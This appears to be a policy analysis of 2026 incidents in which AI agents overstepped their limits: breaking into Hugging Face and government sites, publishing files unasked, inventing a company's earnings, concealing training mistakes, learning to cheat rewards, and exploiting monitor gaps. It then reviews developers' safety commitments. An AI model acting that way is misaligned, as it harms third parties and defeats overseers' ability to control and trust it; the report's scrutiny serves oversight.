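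On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In the earliest, from October 2025, a model put files on a public website without asking the user. In another, a model looked for other people's leaked access keys, failed to get the information it needed and then made up a company's earnings. Models also tried to conceal their mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these incidents did damage comparable to the Hugging Face attack, but a customer choosing an agent for accounting work would have wanted to know about the invented earnings.

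The same day, OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing incidents. Any employee can now flag a case for review, and staff who want to publish it but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. Incidents that are ready to disclose should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. Attacks on outside organisations, which matter most to outsiders, would often fall into this group and so have the weakest deadline.

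OpenAI followed the procedure reasonably well in its first test. It described the incident of Sunday 20 September by the following Friday, within five business days. It was slower to report the end of the training pause that followed. Training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have believed that training was still paused.

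Other organisations waited longer to hear about older incidents. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal roughly three months after the event. On 25 September the company said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The commission said the agents hadn't accessed anything confidential. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected to its agents.

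Some of the delay was probably unintentional, because OpenAI found many of these incidents only when it went back through old records after July. Its technical report is also far more informative than the official responses that Richards and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database. But Google confirmed its May incident only after journalists had reported it, and customers could hardly have reacted to the incident before those reports.

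### Whether the fixes worked

The incident of 20 September came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stronger controls. The first round of fixes did not prevent it, but detection seems to have become much faster. In the summer, 54 days passed between an agent's first unauthorised access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate properly. In September, judging by the company's own dates, OpenAI caught the problem and began its pause on the same day.

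OpenAI's internal discovery is a more likely trigger for the second pause than bad publicity. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, five days before OpenAI disclosed the incidents at government websites. Condon reported that the pause came just hours after that disclosure, but publicity may only have affected when the company announced it.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on breaking out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. One was in a widely used program for compressing data, so the search also helped companies unconnected to OpenAI. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it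 found no route "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

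Disclosures became more frequent after July, but many of the incidents had happened earlier and came to light because OpenAI was looking harder. The increase therefore doesn't show that the fixes made matters worse. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether agents have become safer, since a developer with no monitoring would have nothing to disclose.

Anthropic blamed its agents' three break-ins on an outside tester's mistake in setting up the test environment, but admitted that its own checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" (Anthropic). It has since added tests for this behaviour, such as a deliberately faulty hacking exercise that a model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets. It also built a filter that blocks an agent's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

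If being caught by the filter during training lowers the reward, a model may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to behave. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the filter to avoid encouraging this. According to Fortune (2026), both companies named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem, because models can learn that cheating earns the reward. Finding and replacing every environment that rewards cheating takes longer than installing a filter.

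On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a longer account of its safeguards, which IT之家 summarises in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a connection to the live internet, and says the Hugging Face attack showed that it can't rely on sandboxes alone. It has also built a control room that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI accepts that its new procedures will slow releases. Models remain harder to contain once staff start using them, because employees may connect them to the internet, internal messages and the company's code.

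In September OpenAI had gone further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement-learning run (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). The proposal is modeled on the "safety case" used in aviation and nuclear power, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make an equally rigorous argument for AI.

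### Investigations by governments

Huang could cite the summer of 2026 to support his view that a company will pause if it senses that it is losing control. OpenAI and Anthropic lost time, money and at least one product launch without being under a court order. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, so he seemed unlikely to sue. OpenAI's customers weren't harmed, since the incident hadn't affected their data or OpenAI's products.

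But the companies had good reason to worry about governments. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to restrict or withdraw models, and by the end of that month its regulators were in talks with both companies. In early September the American senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

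Hawley's investigation can't have directly caused the first pause, which ended before the investigation began. The FTC's investigation could have influenced both pauses if the companies knew about it, but it started too early to have been prompted by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have expected some official reaction as soon as it connected its agents to a crime that the police already knew about. An expected investigation can affect a company just as an expected lawsuit can, but no date shows when the expectation began, so this explanation can't be tested by comparing dates.

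The companies mostly deny that they were simply reacting to incidents. OpenAI described its new measures in August as part of a broader tightening of standards as its models became more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is partly credible, because it was also preparing to release Astra, which it thought might have dangerous hacking abilities. News reports included the reassignment of about 150 product engineers to security among Anthropic's August measures, but Gizmodo noted that the moves had begun in early April, months before the company disclosed any break-in and at about the time it decided not to release its Mythos model publicly. The reassignment was therefore a precaution rather than a response to the July disclosures.

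California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, attributes the Hugging Face hack to commercial pressure. He sued OpenAI on 16 November and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. These are allegations, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found. That reply is partly fair, but if every developer has the problem, that doesn't obviously strengthen the case for leaving it to each company's judgement.

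The lawsuit came too late to cause the pauses, but it could affect what OpenAI does next. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation (*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, far too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count many more violations, for instance if it found that OpenAI had misled many users. Bonta's other demands are more threatening than the basic penalty. He wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to, and he wants a judge to order changes in how it works (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press, 2026).

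OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on the day Bonta filed the lawsuit, but it must have been negotiating them for some time, so the lawsuit is unlikely to be the reason. Observers disagree about whether OpenAI acted voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced OpenAI to act, because the company linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company for acting when "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", although he thinks the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. The accord isn't legally binding, so both descriptions are partly right.

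### Pausing without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay in January if he wasn't satisfied with progress, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said no safety incident had led to the decision. If so, the delay is a precaution taken before an incident, which the worked example suggested a purely self-interested company might put off. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and calling for legislation on the pace of AI development, so it had other reasons to be seen taking care.

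OpenAI used its own pause to argue for shared rules. According to InfoCom, it said that stopping training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. It argued that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. That argument suits OpenAI, but the company was still admitting that a developer can suffer commercially for stopping. Its two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. If Anthropic's pause runs past January while OpenAI keeps training, it will be a harder test of whether a company will accept that disadvantage.

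## Whether companies keep their published safety promises

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their agents in the summer of 2026 in response to break-ins. A company can also publish in advance what it will do about a danger. If it keeps that promise, the safeguard is ready before anyone is hurt, which would answer the objection that self-interested companies wait for the first incident before they act.

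Companies have kept some of these promises much better than others, and they do best when keeping the promise also helps sell the product. Four leading developers have weakened one of their most expensive promises, which was to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous.

### Promises to the White House in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), protect their model weights, reward outsiders who reported problems, watermark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

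Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered them for each of the 16 companies using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76 per cent. The team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people guessing at random, with about as many yeses, would have agreed roughly half the time, so the scoring involved a fair amount of judgement.

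The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
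| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Red-team their models internally | 7 |
| Report their safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Share non-public information about risks with the government | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |

Every company described what its models could do. These descriptions also serve as advertising, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards them. Fewer than a third of the companies published any safety evaluations, which are less flattering.

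The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Elsewhere the paper gives 23 per cent, apparently because it scores the software company Palantir at zero in one place and 100 per cent in another.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly, and describing defences in detail may help thieves. Some of the companies also hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score 67 per cent, so security concerns can't fully explain why the others published less.

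Eight companies also scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. A zero is more damning here because such a programme works only if people know about it.

High scores can also be misleading. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, but companies that made no audio or images got full marks automatically. Watermarking accounted for four of the 30 questions, so these companies started with 13 per cent, which was Apple's entire score. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, but its rules were later found to allow its chatbots to flirt with children.

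Companies sometimes judged their own compliance generously. Meta said that publishing documents fulfilled its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public documents.

### What the promises changed

The study can't show whether the promises changed how companies behave. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored each one once, so they can't compare signers with non-signers or a company's conduct before and after it signed.

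The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the extra two months probably mattered little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean that those companies had partly promised to do what they were already doing.

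Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum publishes guidance on how to carry out safety commitments, which may have helped. But its six members are also among the richest companies in the study and can more easily afford staff to carry out their commitments and write about them.

The wording of the commitments makes their effect even harder to judge. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4, so a company that never built such a model could argue that it had promised nothing. The administration changed the wording in September to cover any model stronger than the company's own previous best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model under either wording.

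They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and how to judge whether it has been met, suit each company's role, and require public progress reports. Anthropic already publishes a page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. This makes checking easier, although the company still chooses what goes on the page.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, tries to compare companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded nine developers in six areas. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

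| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The grades partly reflect the institute's own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who are seriously worried about advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a statement the institute had organised against developing superintelligence. A company could therefore keep every promise and still lose marks for disagreeing with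 the institute.

The grades also mostly measure how good a company's policies are, and the institute says it can't independently verify what companies report. A company may get an F because it promised little, and one with a B- may not have kept its promises. The index is more useful for its record of what each company has written, which other people can check.

At least two companies that signed the Seoul pledge broke a promise that is easy to check against that record. Signatories had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed, but neither had published a framework by June 2026. In its answers to the institute, Z.ai confirmed that it had not published one.

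Five companies answered the institute's questionnaire. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, while Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs. The institute asked companies giving that second answer to list what was missing, but the published answers from Anthropic and Meta contain no such list. OpenAI said it was still implementing its current framework, about a year after publishing it. Companies graded themselves and could interpret the options as they liked, so OpenAI's answer may be more careful than the others.

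Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire, but it told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses that download its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. This is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't publish the framework it had pledged to publish.

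### How the promises to pause changed

The institute's most serious charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous levels. Successive versions of the frameworks show how three of the companies did this.

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it wouldn't release a model whose risk remained "high" after it had added safeguards, or further develop one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 it added that it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason is that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

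According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI can use the clause only if it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful developer. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

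Anthropic made the clearest promise. In its first framework, from September 2023, it said it would pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to make them safe. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and whether it will consider a pause now depends partly on its lead over competitors. Anthropic said that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

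In the current version, from April 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers make a strong case that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments are less ambitious. They include keeping its protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and publishing a risk report every three to six months.

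When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may also consider how its risks and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If this comparison plays a major role, the decision needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. These approval rules replace part of Anthropic's earlier promise about what it would do.

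In May 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development or take other protective steps. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of the protections it recommended might depend on whether other developers adopted them too, arguing that one company's protections against theft are worth much less to society if other companies don't have them. Reviewers for the institute concluded that Google DeepMind has since effectively voided its pause commitments. The April 2026 version of its policy leaves the decision on external release to "the appropriate governance function", and the institute couldn't identify which body could stop a release that senior executives wanted.

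Google DeepMind's revisions to its framework also added protections against manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and dangerous uses inside the company. Meta extended its framework to cover loss of control over AI, although a reviewer thought Meta too had retreated from its promise to pause.

These changes fit poorly with the Seoul pledge, which all four companies signed and haven't withdrawn from. It commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. The pledge makes no exception for a rival's behaviour. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can satisfy the pledge by changing them.

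### The dispute under California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. On 5 February 2026, only weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law. It argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

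OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. OpenAI had found no such autonomy when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, though it accepted that the tests were indirect and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The institute's summary of the framework supports the watchdog's reading, since it lists safeguards against misalignment among those required at the High level and doesn't mention autonomy as a condition. OpenAI's rule still makes some practical sense, because a model that can break into a computer but can't follow a long plan is less of a threat to its own developer. The company told the institute that strong hacking skills could remove an obstacle for a model inclined to escape or sabotage research, and that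 such a model could plausibly succeed if it also had long-range autonomy.

OpenAI may therefore have intended a sensible rule but written a different one. It could have corrected the wording before the release, since the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If developers can instead explain after a release what an ambiguous passage meant, a legal duty to follow the framework does very little to restrain them.

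The attack on Hugging Face, over which California later sued OpenAI, doesn't settle the dispute, because it mainly involved a different model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could settle more of these arguments if they saw more than companies choose to publish. Anthropic and then OpenAI made pledges on embedded evaluators in September 2026 that would allow this.

Two months earlier, the institute's reviewers had found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which may make testers less willing to criticise them. OpenAI also said that its own staff had been using the model widely before outside testing finished. Evaluators already inside the company could examine a model during that period, when problems like those of the summer can arise.

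OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators about nine weeks after making the pledge, which is quick compared with how the Seoul pledge was carried out. The value of these agreements will depend largely on whether OpenAI can redact findings it dislikes, as it could in the Hugging Face investigation.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and submit to an outside auditor and oversight by their boards. The monitoring is meant to prevent models from hacking or gaining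 unintended access to other systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that summer.

The original page left much unspecified, but the government and the companies have since set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the results of a 3 December meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
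|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since it should be clear whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. The auditor's quality will be harder to judge. The companies do the hiring, and a company could set minimum standards low enough that it already meets them. The wording on board committees is weaker still, because a company that promises only to aim for a meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise.

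The accord also suits some signatories better than others. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so its most important safety decisions may be about who can buy them. Monitoring its own models doesn't cover those decisions. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments for treating very different companies alike.

The threat of a law may help get companies to keep their promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. But Short and Toffel's findings suggest that regular meetings with officials who know what to look for would help more than occasional warnings of a law.

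### Why companies weakened their promises

One explanation for the changes is that companies weaken promises when keeping them would hurt their business. In 2023 they had little to lose by promising to pause, because no model was close to the thresholds. As models improved, they had more to lose by keeping that promise. All four weakened the same kind of commitment, while several added less demanding ones, such as reports and new categories of risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also cited rivals in their reasons, as the competition view would predict. Anthropic's greater willingness to pause when it has a large lead matches the race model, in which a team that is well ahead takes more care.

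The other explanation is that the companies designed their early promises badly and were right to revise them. The White House commitments were vague, and in some of them companies promised to protect things they hardly had. Anthropic's framework focused on risks such as biological weapons, and even its current version has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet in April 2026 the company held back its Mythos model, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work that summer, after both had weakened their promises to pause. The written promises were therefore a poor guide to what the companies would do, sometimes because the companies were more careful than they had promised to be.

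Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a less careful rival has a 5 per cent chance. If the careful developer stops and the rival doesn't change, the total risk falls from about 7 per cent to 5. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk above about 7 per cent. That could happen if the rival gained the careful developer's customers and influence, or if safety researchers lost access to the strongest models. But the rival might also take more care once it had less competition. The argument could therefore be right, but a company that uses it should explain why stopping would make its rivals so much more dangerous.

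The poor-design explanation works well for the 2023 White House commitments but is less convincing for the promises to pause, because a company that finds a flaw in a promise can replace it with a better-designed one that is just as strict. Anthropic could have named the exact conditions under which it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. The new versions mostly leave the decision to pause to the companies' own leaders and boards.

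Laws like California's, which require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, may unintentionally encourage them to write less demanding ones. Anthropic now publishes two documents, one that uses the law's harm thresholds and another, its older voluntary policy, that covers the most extreme risks. Separating them may just make legal compliance simpler. But a legislature that wants developers to stop at a particular danger level probably has to set that level itself.
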